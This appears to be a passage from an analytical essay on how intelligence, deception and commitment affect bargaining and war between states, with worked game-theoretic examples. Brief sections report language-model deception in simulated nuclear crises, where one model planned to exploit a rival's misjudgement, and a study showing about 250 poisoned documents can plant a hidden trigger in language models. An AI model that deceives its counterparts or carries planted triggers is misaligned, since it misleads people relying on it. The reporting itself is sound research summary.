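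A state may also face both kinds of opponent at once. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, studies a state with one adversary that would exploit weakness and another that would attack to keep it from becoming strong. Whether the state stays ambiguous about its strength depends partly on how accurate the adversaries' intelligence is. Saddam told American interrogators after his capture that Iran had worried him more than the United States. If that was true, the doubt he wanted Iran to have about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction also affected the United States, which invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

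*Why Leaders Lie*, a book on deception in international politics, argues instead that Saddam told the truth about his weapons of mass destruction before the war, while senior American officials lied about what they knew. Iraq did declare in December 2002 that it had no such weapons, and inspectors had returned the month before. Both accounts can be partly right, because years of obstruction and missing records had made Iraq's true statement hard to believe.

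Baliga and Sjöström also find that ambiguity about whether B is armed can benefit the stronger state. If inspections always revealed when B was unarmed, some versions of A would attack, so B would have more reason to build real weapons. Doubt can deter an attack at less expense than weapons. An intelligence service that could find out whether B was armed would have much the same effect as compulsory inspections, so it could push B to arm.

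### Deceiving an AI system

Image-recognition systems can make mistakes that a person would not. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes too small for people to notice could make a neural network misidentify a picture. In 2018 another team altered the surface of a real stop sign so that a classifier identified it as a speed-limit sign. Alterations that fool one model often fool others. Training on altered images makes a system harder to fool, but researchers have not found a complete defence.

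An AI system that has not been trained on a particular trick resembles Crawford's credulous opponent, and if A relies on a single system, the trick can mislead A wherever that system is used. However, A can retrain the system once it notices the trick, so B may get only one important use out of it.

B could also try to corrupt the training data for A's models. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 corrupted documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes. An attacker may therefore not need to control a large share of the training data. But the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment does not show that B could make a model misjudge B's army.

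Synthetic media can mislead both people and machines. In a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, participants correctly classified faces as real or computer-generated only 48 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing. Context can still expose a forgery. In March 2022 a fabricated video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender, but he quickly denied it and the video had no visible effect on the fighting. Convincing forgeries also give A less reason to believe a genuine recording that an honest B releases to prove its strength.

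Language models may also help B plan a deception. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises and kept their private plans separate from their public signals. One model wrote that an accidental escalation had probably made its rival overestimate its willingness to take risks, and that it would exploit this impression. Claude used unpredictability as a strategy on 14 percent of turns, while GPT-5.2 never did. The games did not require the models to carry out a physical deception, such as building a dummy army or keeping thousands of soldiers quiet.

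A can detect decoys more reliably by combining different kinds of sensors. A painted plywood tank may look real in a photograph, but it gives off no heat, returns the wrong radar signal and has no crew using a radio. If a decoy has a 70 percent chance of fooling each of four independent sensors, it has only a 24 percent chance of fooling all four. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that more varied sensors and faster computing were making even nuclear forces harder to hide. B can build decoys that also imitate heat and radar signals, but each addition makes them more expensive.

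A should still be careful with apparent tanks that pass, because some may be decoys. If half the apparent tanks are fake and every real one passes, A can be 59 percent sure that a tank is real after it passes one sensor and 81 percent sure after it passes four. Fewer decoys pass all four, but A is more likely to act on one that does. The calculation fails if the sensors are not independent, for example if a single program interprets all of their data.

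### Evidence from Ukraine

An article in War on the Rocks argues that secrecy is no longer the key to strategic success because of open sources and public intelligence. American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 were correct, and publishing them helped build a coalition against Russia.

Russia and Ukraine have kept deceiving each other despite constant observation. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2022 that, according to Ukrainian officials, wooden decoys of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The officials had an interest in publicizing the success, but a cruise missile costs far more than a wooden decoy, so even a few wasted missiles would have justified the expense.

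Russia laid tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that this could make the aircraft harder for image-recognition software to identify. Russia has also sent large numbers of unarmed drones alongside armed ones, which forces Ukraine to use ammunition on the decoys. Cheap decoys are as useful to the stronger side as to the weaker one.

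Sensors have made it difficult to hide a large force in Ukraine, but it is still possible to hide what the force is for. Ukraine's advance into the Russian region of Kursk in August 2024 surprised Russia despite constant drone surveillance of the front. Observers could see some of the troops but could not tell their purpose.

### Better offers and offers that B must refuse

In the earlier example, where B is resolute with a probability of 40 percent, suppose a resolute B always shows some sign of resolve, such as a costly mobilisation, and an irresolute B tries to fake it. A knows how often fakes succeed but cannot tell a successful fake from a real sign.

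| How often an irresolute B's fakes succeed | Irresolute B's average payoff | A's average payoff | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0% |
| 40% | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.81 | 40% |

B gains from getting better at faking the sign of resolve only until its fakes succeed half the time. Beyond that, the sign is too unreliable for A to answer it with a generous offer, so A makes the low offer to everyone. A resolute B, whose sign is genuine, then has to refuse and fight. States that could fake the sign easily would do better if they could credibly promise not to.

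The outcome changes if A misjudges how good the fakes are. If A trusts its sources too much, thinking that fakes succeed 40 percent of the time when they always do, an irresolute B always gets 0.25 and A keeps only 0.75, but there is no war. If A is too suspicious of its sources, thinking that fakes succeed 60 percent of the time when they never do, it ignores good evidence and runs a 40 percent risk of war.

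A reputation for deception can also lead A to underestimate B's military strength. Suppose satellite images show 100 tanks in B's army, all of them real, and A's true chance of winning is 0.6. Because B has used decoys before, A assumes that 40 of the tanks are fake and puts its chance at 0.75. With war costs of 0.1 for each side, A offers B 0.15, but B will accept no less than 0.3. B's reputation makes it harder to convince A that the tanks are real. B could invite A's officers to inspect them, but that would reveal their exact locations and help A target them.

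## Whether transparency makes a weaker state's commitments credible

B can also gain by letting A see a real commitment. Schelling argued that a negotiator can get better terms by giving up the ability to accept worse ones. He called such a commitment a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice" (quoted in Baliga and Sjöström). The commitment helps only if the other side learns of it in time.

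Suppose A's probability of winning a war, p, is 0.7 and war costs each side 0.1, so B will accept 0.2 and A will concede at most 0.4. B then binds itself to refuse anything below 0.35. If A sees this commitment before making its offer, it offers 0.35, because keeping 0.65 is better than the 0.6 it would get from a war. If A does not see it, A offers 0.2, B has to refuse, and they fight. A's ability to see the commitment prevents a war and gets B an extra 0.15.

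As in longer negotiations, B may not know the most that A would concede. If B thinks this limit is equally likely to be 0.33 or 0.4, holding out for 0.35 leads to war half the time and gives B 0.275 on average, while holding out for 0.33 gives B 0.33 for certain.

### Commitments seen through noise

Intelligence about a commitment can be wrong. Suppose that binding itself lowers B's payoff by 0.03, perhaps because it has to grant political favours, and that A's source correctly reports whether B has done so 90 percent of the time. If A were certain that B had bound itself, it would treat any report to the contrary as an error and still offer 0.35. But then B could skip the commitment, avoid that loss and still get 0.35. If neither side randomises, then in the only equilibrium B does not bind itself and A offers 0.2. The same is true if the source is right 99.9 percent of the time.

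Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice can eliminate the advantage of committing first. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. In Bagwell's game, one of those equilibria is close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. B's situation has the same structure, with three equilibria:

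| How often B binds itself | What A offers | Risk of war | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Always 0.2 | 0% | 0.200 |
| 96% of the time | 0.35 after a report of a commitment; otherwise 0.35 three quarters of the time | 2% | 0.316 |
| 25% of the time | 0.35 a quarter of the time after a report of a commitment; otherwise 0.2 | 19% | 0.204 |

With a perfect source, B would get 0.32, so B keeps nearly all the value of commitment in the second equilibrium. In the third, A is so sceptical that B's commitments mostly lead to war. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a theory for choosing among equilibria that selects the one most favourable to commitment, but governments need not follow it.

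In a laboratory experiment, students' play was closer to the second equilibrium than to Bagwell's prediction. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had pairs of students play a game in which the first mover could earn 4.80 German marks by committing successfully, compared with 3.20 in Bagwell's equilibrium. With 1 percent noise, 13 of 20 first movers committed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10 percent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. The students knew exactly how noisy the signal was and learned the true choice after each round, advantages that governments rarely have.

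Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, object that Bagwell's argument requires the observer to be certain what the other side has done before looking. They argue that real observers always have some doubt and therefore want to look, so commitments can have value. They also consider a first mover that does not know whether anyone can see its choice. In their example of two competing firms, there is an equilibrium in which the first mover commits without randomising if the chance of being seen is at least 75 percent.

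B needs much less than that. Suppose A either sees B's commitment perfectly or sees nothing, and B does not know which. Skipping the commitment saves B 0.03 but loses it 0.15 if A can see, so B commits whenever the chance that A can see is above 20 percent. A can work this out, so it offers 0.35 even when it sees nothing. A source that is often silent but never wrong can therefore support B's commitments without any risk of war, unlike one that always reports but is sometimes wrong.

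### When looking is expensive

Observing another state costs money, because it takes agents, satellites and analysts. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower has to pay even a small cost to observe the leader's action, the outcome in many standard games is the same as if the follower could not observe the action at all. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational.

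Solan and Yariv (2004), in *Games with espionage*, study games in which one player can buy noisy information about what the other has decided to do. In one example, an established shop can fight a newcomer with low prices or share the market. The newcomer spies only if the shop would do better by publicly committing first. In the simple games they analyse, a player who buys information acts on it as if it were certain, although it may be wrong.

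The table suggests why. In the second equilibrium, A gets 0.65 on average, the same as it would get by ignoring its source and always offering 0.35. A would therefore pay nothing for the source, since information is worth buying only if A expects to gain by acting on it.

Suppose A can pay 0.015 to see for certain whether B has bound itself. In one equilibrium, B binds itself 90 percent of the time, A looks one time in five and otherwise offers 0.35, and there is no war. B has to skip the commitment occasionally, or A would have no reason to look. Similarly, in Solan and Yariv's 1998 version, only some established shops fight newcomers when spying is cheap. But in another equilibrium, B binds itself 30 percent of the time, A offers 0.2 whenever it does not look, and the risk of war is 24 percent.

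The target of spying may want the spy to be accurate. *Industrial Espionage with a Noisy Intelligence* (Tauman and Barrachina, 2012) models a firm that spies on a monopolist before deciding whether to enter its market. If both firms know how accurate the spy is, the monopolist benefits from a perfect spy and the spying firm prefers a less accurate one. If only the spying firm knows the accuracy, these preferences are reversed. So B may gain from A's insight into its commitments if both know how good that insight is, but lose if only A knows.

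### Ways for a state to bind itself

A leader can make a public promise that would be damaging to break. Political scientists call the damage an audience cost. For B's leader to hold out for 0.35 when war is worth only 0.2, the audience cost has to be at least 0.15. A can easily record the promise, but it has to estimate the audience cost from polls, party quarrels and private conversations.

Even the leader may misjudge the penalty. Schelling pointed out that after the Cuban missile crisis, it was hard to predict whether people would see the removal of Soviet missiles, with 15,000 troops left behind, as a defeat for Moscow or for Washington. In a more recent example from Baliga and Sjöström, Vladimir Putin held an elaborate ceremony in September 2022 to claim four Ukrainian regions that his forces only partly controlled. The ceremony succeeded as a commitment if the penalty he would face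 for giving up the claim is now prohibitive, but an observer cannot determine that from a recording of it.

Public promises are also imprecise. A leader can vow never to give up a province, but can hardly vow to hold out for exactly 35 percent of it. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier) finds that a first mover that can make only certain commitments can do worse than if neither side could commit first. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu 2021) finds that audience costs do not affect whether a mediator can guarantee peace between leaders with private information. As in Fey and Ramsay's model, that depends on whether the stake is large enough to satisfy both states at their strongest.

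B's government could also delegate the decision, for example by giving a border commander standing orders to resist any advance and the ammunition to do so. A could intercept the orders and photograph the ammunition. A would find it harder to learn whether the capital could countermand the orders, or whether the commander would carry them out.

Troops in a fixed position are easier to check. Baliga and Sjöström cite Schelling's view that the Soviet promise to defend Eastern Europe after 1945 was credible because the Soviet army was already there and could not have retreated without a huge loss of prestige. Satellites can also verify commitments to hold troops back. According to an account that Liu cites, the American envoy Robert Gates helped calm a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1990 partly by promising to use American spy satellites to monitor both sides' compliance and to share the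 findings with them.

A state can also make its response automatic. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering nuclear retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. It did not announce the system, and the American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly only in 1993. Such a system cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it, though it may have reassured Soviet leaders that they did not have to launch early. If B's response depended on software and A stole a copy, A could read exactly what the program would do. A would still have to find out whether B was running that version and whether an officer could switch it off.

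A can therefore see B's plan without knowing whether B will stick to it. Fan et al. study an auction in which a spy reports one bidder's offer to a rival, but the bidder may secretly revise it afterwards. Similarly, B's cabinet could instruct its negotiators to refuse anything below 0.35, then accept an offer of 0.2. In this example, A does better to offer 0.35 only if it thinks B is at least 75 percent likely to keep its commitment.

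### How A can respond

If A can see real commitments, it can also detect false ones. As when A learned how resolute B was, the effect depends on what A would otherwise have offered. If A would have dismissed B's announcement and offered 0.2, seeing that the commitment is real prevents a war. If A would have believed the announcement and offered 0.35, better intelligence prevents no war and only reduces a bluffing B's share by 0.15. Transparency therefore helps B when it can bind itself but A doubts its word, and hurts B when it is bluffing and A would have believed it.

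A can also try to commit first. Schelling wrote that if each side knows the other's true limit, "the object is to be first with a firm offer". If A learns that B's leader will make a public vow next week, A could issue an ultimatum today. This works only if B sees that A cannot improve its offer, and B's intelligence services may not be able to check.

A could also avoid learning whether B has committed itself. B would gain nothing by making commitments it knew A could not see, so A could offer 0.2 and keep 0.8 instead of 0.65. A would therefore like to know the least B would accept, but not whether B had committed itself.

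In a similar test, Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, had two players divide 100 points by each making a demand. Both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. One player could choose whether to see the other's demand first. In theory, a player known to be looking gets at most one point, because the other can demand almost everything, while a player known not to be looking can expect half. When the other player could observe this choice, fewer than 40 percent refused to look at first, but more than 85 percent refused by the end of 15 rounds. When the other player could not observe it, refusing brought no advantage, and only about 10 percent refused in the later rounds. A state with well-known satellites and spies would find it very hard to prove that it was not looking.

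A can also try to undo the commitment. Suppose B's leader would lose 0.15 by breaking a promise, but only 0.05 if A agreed to keep the terms secret or to present them as an exchange. B would then accept 0.25 instead of 0.35. In 1962 the United States secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey, which let John F. Kennedy make the concession without facing public criticism. If A knows B's politics well, it is well placed to find such an arrangement. A might also bribe the border commander or disable the automatic system. If B expected A to succeed, it would not spend 0.03 on binding itself.

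### When both sides bind themselves

War can follow if both states commit themselves to incompatible demands. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, each bound by an offer as soon as they sign it. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they cannot reach a deal. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, two bargainers each decide whether to attempt a commitment without knowing whether it will succeed.

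Baliga and Sjöström apply this idea to war. Suppose A now holds 0.7 of the stake and B holds 0.3. Each can try to bind itself to the largest demand the other would accept, which is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. Each attempt succeeds half the time. If neither succeeds, the present division stands. If only one succeeds, the other side gives in. If both succeed, their demands add up to 1.2, more than the whole stake, so they fight. In general, if both states try and each attempt succeeds with probability q, the risk of war is q², which here is 25 percent.

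Both states would do better if neither tried. But whatever B does, A gains at least 0.025 by trying, and the same is true of B. If an attempt costs less than that, both will make one. The outcome changes if one state can see whether the other has succeeded before it makes its own attempt:

| Order of attempts | Risk of war | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's result before trying | 25% | 0.675 | 0.275 |
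| B tries first and A sees the result | 0% | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| A tries first and B sees the result | 0% | 0.725 | 0.275 |

If A sees that B has succeeded in committing itself, A gives in instead of making an incompatible commitment. This prevents the war, but B gets the whole benefit. A gains only if it goes first and B can see the result. B's poor intelligence therefore hurts A too, which gives A good reason to make its commitments as visible as possible.

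Baliga and Sjöström also find that making war more destructive can make it more likely. If war costs each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, a successful commitment gets 0.9 for A or 0.5 for B, so attempting one becomes more attractive. In the basic bargaining model, higher costs only widen the range of possible settlements.

In the 1750s, France and Britain both sent expeditions and built forts to establish claims to the Ohio River valley. According to one historian, neither government wanted a war, but local commanders clashed anyway and neither government felt able to back down. Better intelligence about the other government's intentions might not have helped much, because the commanders' decisions were unforeseen.

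### Agents that can read each other's rules

Commitments made by computer programs might be easier to inspect. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz considered a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

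This solution is brittle because two programs that behave identically but differ by one character will defect against each other. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more flexible program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its response. The small probability prevents the two programs from simulating each other forever.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends this approach to players with private information. In its example, one country does not know whether another's army is strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. The strong country therefore refuses inspection, and the two may go to war.

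Suppose inspection would raise a strong B's share from 0.25 to 0.30, but B would lose 0.1 if the weak point were attacked. B would refuse inspection. If both sides acted through programs that the other could read, B's program could reveal its secrets only to a program that would accept the 0.30 settlement and leave the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players with such programs can reach any efficient outcome that gives each at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. The proof shows only that these outcomes are possible, and the players would still have to agree on one.

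DiGiovanni and Clifton state that today's human institutions and AI systems lack the transparency and the ability to commit that their result requires. A player has to prove that the code it shows controls its behaviour, and sharing that code may reveal its secrets. They suggest placing copies of both programs in a secure box where they can inspect each other. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out information that the other side had refused to disclose. Developers would also have to coordinate, because independently trained neural networks may be unable to understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language models that could read each other's programs behaved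 both cooperatively and deceptively.

A state differs from such a program because its leaders can ignore their written plans and can lose power in an election or a coup. Even if A could predict B's cabinet well, A's forecast would not stop the cabinet from changing its mind.

Conditional disclosure also requires each side to read the other, but here only A can read B. B can still show A a rule that refuses anything below 0.35. But B cannot make the release of its secrets depend on A's rule, because it cannot read that rule and A may already have the secrets. Even if A opened its code to B, A could replace the program later, so B would have no guarantee of A's future restraint.

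## Shifts in power that better information cannot settle

A state that is about to become stronger may also want to bind itself not to make harsher demands later, because even a fully informed rival may fight now to avoid them.

### The condition for preventive war

Fearon extended his bargaining model to many periods. The states divide a stake worth 1 in every period, and each values next period's benefits at a fraction δ of this period's. In each period A makes a demand, and B accepts it or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole stake from then on, and war costs B a one-time sum, c. Both states know that A's chance of winning is p now and will rise to p′ in the next period and stay there.

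If B fights now, it expects

(1 − p)/(1 − δ) − c.

If B waits, A will later leave it only what it would then get from a war, which is 1 − p′ − c(1 − δ) in each period. A can compensate B today, but with no more than today's whole stake, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ[1 − p′ − c(1 − δ)]/(1 − δ).

B fights if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and simplifying gives

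δp′ − p > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose p = 0.5, p′ = 0.9, δ = 0.9 and c = 1. The stake is then worth 10 over all periods, so the war cost c is a tenth of it, as in earlier examples. The left side of the condition is 0.31 and the right side is 0.01, so B fights. War now is worth 4 to B, while waiting is worth at most 1 because A will take everything from the next period on.

If war also costs A 1, each state expects 4 from fighting now, while a permanent equal split would give each 5. But next period A could get 8 by fighting, so it would not keep to the equal split. Better intelligence about B would not solve this problem, because the doubt is about whether A will keep its own promise.

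Giving B more information can even cause the war. If B did not know that A was about to grow stronger, it would accept 0.4 of the stake today and stay at peace. Fearon points out that this contradicts Blainey, since the states fight partly because they agree about their relative strength. B may fight to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even if it expects no future attack. For example, if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia in 1990, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over American oil supplies.

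In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria could not have held it to that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that this problem caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks it made them more willing to risk war.

### How large the shift has to be

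Powell gives a more general condition, which does not depend on who makes the offers. Let V be the value of the stake over all periods, M(A) and M(B) what each state can secure by fighting now, and M′(A) what A can secure by fighting next period. The states cannot avoid war if

δM′(A) − M(A) > V − [M(A) + M(B)].

The left side is the growth in A's power, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting now. In the example, A can secure 4 now and 8 next period. The 8 is worth 7.2 today, so A's power grows by 3.2, which is more than the 2 that the states save through peace.

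By this condition, war is unavoidable if A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to more than about 0.77. In Fearon's version, a rise to just over 0.57 is enough, because A keeps all the later savings from peace. If A's chance will rise to somewhere between those figures, the outcome depends on what B expects to get in later periods. B will do at least as well by waiting as by fighting now if it expects an average of at least a third of the stake.

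An intelligence advantage can therefore cause a preventive war by making the future peace worse for B. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise to 0.6, and B's cost of war will vary slightly each period, so A has to keep estimating it. The least B will accept will average 0.3. If A has to add a safety margin of 0.04 to its offers, B can expect 0.34, which is better than fighting now, so it waits. If A knows B's limit exactly, B can expect only 0.3, which is worse than fighting now, so it fights.

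Powell also shows that a first-strike advantage works like a shift in power. A state that negotiates when it could attack gives its rival the chance to attack first, so its own position worsens while it talks.

Concessions that strengthen the other side can have the same effect, but only if they change the odds abruptly. If each piece of territory makes A slightly stronger, A can make a series of small demands, and B never does better by fighting. But if one mountain pass would make A much stronger, B may fight to keep it. Powell calculates that when war destroys a fifth of the stake and both states are patient, war is certain only if control of the pass would raise A's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points.

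### Intelligence that also improves fighting

Suppose A's satellites find B's missile launchers. A now has a better estimate of B's strength, but it can also destroy the launchers more easily, so p, its chance of winning, has risen. If B expects A to build such a satellite network, it faces the preventive-war problem. With Fearon's numbers, B would attack to stop a network that would raise p from 0.5 to 0.6.

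Knowing where launchers are is most useful at the start of a war, before they move, and this rewards striking first. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks while its information is fresh, but 0.5 if B attacks first. War costs B 0.1. It costs A 0.3, because B has hidden missiles with which to retaliate. A will hold back if it has at least 0.45 of the stake, and B will hold back if A has at most 0.6, so they can settle anywhere in between.

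If A also finds the hidden missiles and its cost of war falls to 0.1, A will attack unless it has at least 0.65 of the stake. B will still attack if A has more than 0.6, so no division keeps both states from attacking. Such a discovery would be especially dangerous between nuclear powers. Fearon adds that the problem arises only if striking first improves a state's chance of winning. If striking first only reduces the attacker's losses, the states can still reach a settlement, though from a narrower range.

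B can protect its forces by moving them more often or building more of them, but it would have to keep doing so. Powell describes how a permanent burden like this can lead to war. In 1953 Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the cost of deterring the Soviet Union continued indefinitely, the United States might have to consider starting a war. In the example where each state loses 1 from a war, peace saves the two states a total of 2 out of the 10 at stake. If B had to spend more than 2 in every period to keep its forces safe, and a war would end that expense, the two states would lose more from peace than from war.

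### Inspections that would help an attacker

States could avoid some shifts in power by agreeing to limit their weapons and letting inspectors check, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a transparency–security trade-off. Inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating may also help the other side attack. They prove that without this trade-off, the states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could allow more inspection.

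Suppose B would gain 0.2 by secretly arming under an agreement but lose 0.1 if inspectors caught it. B then complies only if the chance of being caught, t, is at least two thirds. But inspections also reveal B's defences, which raises A's expected value from war from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.3t. A can get no more than 0.65 from a deal, because B could refuse the agreement and go on arming, which is worth 0.35 to it. A will attack if t is above one half, since war is then worth more to it than any deal. No level of inspection can therefore both stop B from arming and keep A from attacking. If the inspectors revealed only half as much about B's defences, A would not gain by attacking at any level of inspection, and a deal would be possible.

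Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s fits this account. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate the weapons without also learning about his security. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials worried that granting the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman think this fear explains the obstruction better than a wish to keep Iran unsure about Iraq's weapons, the motive that investigators emphasised after the war.

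Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could count battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors in factories, because civilian plants could quickly switch to bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

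The United States and the Soviet Union worked around the problem in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides eventually banned land-based intermediate-range missiles and used a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

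An intelligence advantage can make a deal easier if A can already see what it needs to from a distance, because B then gives away no further secrets by signing. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, after a similar proposal had failed in 1964. But if the agreement also limits A, B has to check on A and may need inspectors to do it.

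### Watching a rival arm in secret

In Fearon's condition, A grows stronger whatever either state does. Debs and Monteiro argue that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a state can decide not to make. The threat of a preventive attack is enough to deter an investment that the rival can see. In a reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, David Lake calls the delay between investing and becoming stronger the key innovation in their model, because it gives the rival time to attack.

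Now let B be the state that might grow stronger. Suppose B has 0.3 of the stake, and new weapons would cost it 0.05 and raise its share to 0.5. If A attacks before the weapons are ready, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.2. A would rather attack than face an armed B, but it would rather leave an unarmed B alone. A's intelligence service sometimes misses secret arming but never raises a false alarm.

If the service detects arming more than half the time, B is better off not arming. If it is less reliable, each state has to be unpredictable, so A sometimes attacks without evidence of arming, and some of those attacks are mistakes.

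| Chance that A detects secret arming | Chance that B arms | Risk of war | Share of wars in which B was unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 30% | 59% | 63% | 36% |
| 45% | 65% | 45% | 18% |
| Above 50% | 0% | 0% | – |

Better monitoring makes B more likely to arm here, but it still makes war less likely, because A becomes less inclined to attack when it finds nothing.

These figures assume that B knows how good A's monitoring is. Suppose instead that A gets a perfect source after B has decided whether to arm, and B does not know about the source. If A had thought there was a 30 percent chance that B was arming, it would not have attacked without evidence, so the source raises the risk of war from zero to 30 percent. If A had put the chance at 70 percent, it would have attacked anyway, so the source lowers the risk from 100 to 70 percent. Monitoring therefore prevents war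 when B takes it into account before arming or when A would otherwise attack on suspicion, but it triggers war when B is already arming and A would otherwise have left it alone.

Monitors may also have to track a programme's progress. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) describes a model Coe built with Muhammet Bas in which one state tries to develop nuclear weapons and another sees its progress imperfectly. The model produces repeated crises, surprise breakthroughs and mistaken preventive wars. A state may also reject an early agreement because it expects a better one once its programme has advanced, so some states may start a programme largely to bargain it away.

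In *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012), new weapons arrive at random, and war is more likely if the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable. Suppose A's chance of winning might rise from 0.5 to 0.9 next period, as in Fearon's example, but will otherwise stay at 0.5 permanently. B then fights only if it believes the chance of the rise is above one in six.

States act on what they expect, so they may attack to prevent a shift in power that would never have happened, or wait and be surprised. In June 1946 Harry Truman wrote a note to himself about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin, but he did nothing to stop the Soviet nuclear programme. Bas and Coe think this was partly because American leaders expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb than it did. The Soviets tested their first in 1949.

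### A race towards advanced AI

Oscar Delaney's essay *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?* applies the commitment problem to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He estimates that a country developing it alone would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. It could then break any earlier treaty, and other states could not punish it. Its rivals might therefore attack first, even if they would gladly accept a share of the wealth the technology produced. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a similar argument in 2025.

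One reader of the essay puts that chance below 10 percent, because it would be very hard to reliably destroy another country's nuclear deterrent using AI. The disagreement matters a great deal in the example above, where B fights if it puts the chance of a shift above one in six. But that example assumes that the cost of war is fairly low. If war cost B more than 4, or two fifths of everything in dispute, B would not attack even if it was certain to lose its whole share later. A nuclear war could easily cost that much, unless B believed that its survival as a state was at stake.

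B might instead sabotage A's data centres, losing less than it would in a full war. Bas and Coe note that such a limited attack may only delay the rival, so B might have to repeat it.

Another reader expects advanced AI to look like an ordinary commercial product and its military uses to develop slowly and almost unnoticed. A slow shift is less dangerous in Fearon's model because A can compensate B while the shift is under way. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in ten equal steps, there is no war. A leaves B 0.76 of the stake in the first period and gradually takes more. An AI lead of only a few months might not last long enough to produce a shift of this size.

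A sudden shift could also pass without war if B did not see it coming. Delaney thinks that states can estimate the size of a rival's data centres from satellite images, but find it much harder to learn which algorithms run on them. B might therefore notice A's progress too late to act, or attack a project that was about to fail. A may know that its project is failing and still be unable to convince B. Delaney favours more openness about AI capabilities but acknowledges that B might find what it learns alarming.

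Delaney also suggests using better lie detectors to show that leaders intend to keep their treaties. But in Fearon's model, A may sincerely intend to keep its promise today and still have good reason to break it next year. Delaney's other proposal, an AI system that refuses to help its own country overpower others, addresses this problem more directly, but B would still need to know that A could not retrain or replace the system.

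A could also share its technology. Fearon compares this to the old European practice in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains. Bas and Coe are sceptical of transfers made before a new weapon arrives, because such transfers do not stop the later shift in power, and the weaker side will soon ask for more. Sharing the AI itself is different because it limits how strong A becomes. In Fearon's example, A would have to share enough to keep its chance of winning below about 0.57, giving up most of the military advantage it had hoped to gain.

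## The record of states that held an intelligence advantage

### Reconnaissance satellites

The broadest evidence on states that can watch a rival's forces concerns reconnaissance satellites. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) compared pairs of states from 1950 to 2010, looking at which states had these satellites and which pairs had serious militarised disputes. These were disputes that involved the use or threat of military force and caused high casualties.

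Serious disputes were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. The result for pairs with one owner, which are closer to the situation of A and B, is reassuring because a state that could see a weaker neighbour's army might have used that information to attack. The result for pairs with two owners suggests that it is safer still if B can also observe A. Neither result shows how the terms of the bargain changed, and B may have stayed at peace by conceding more.

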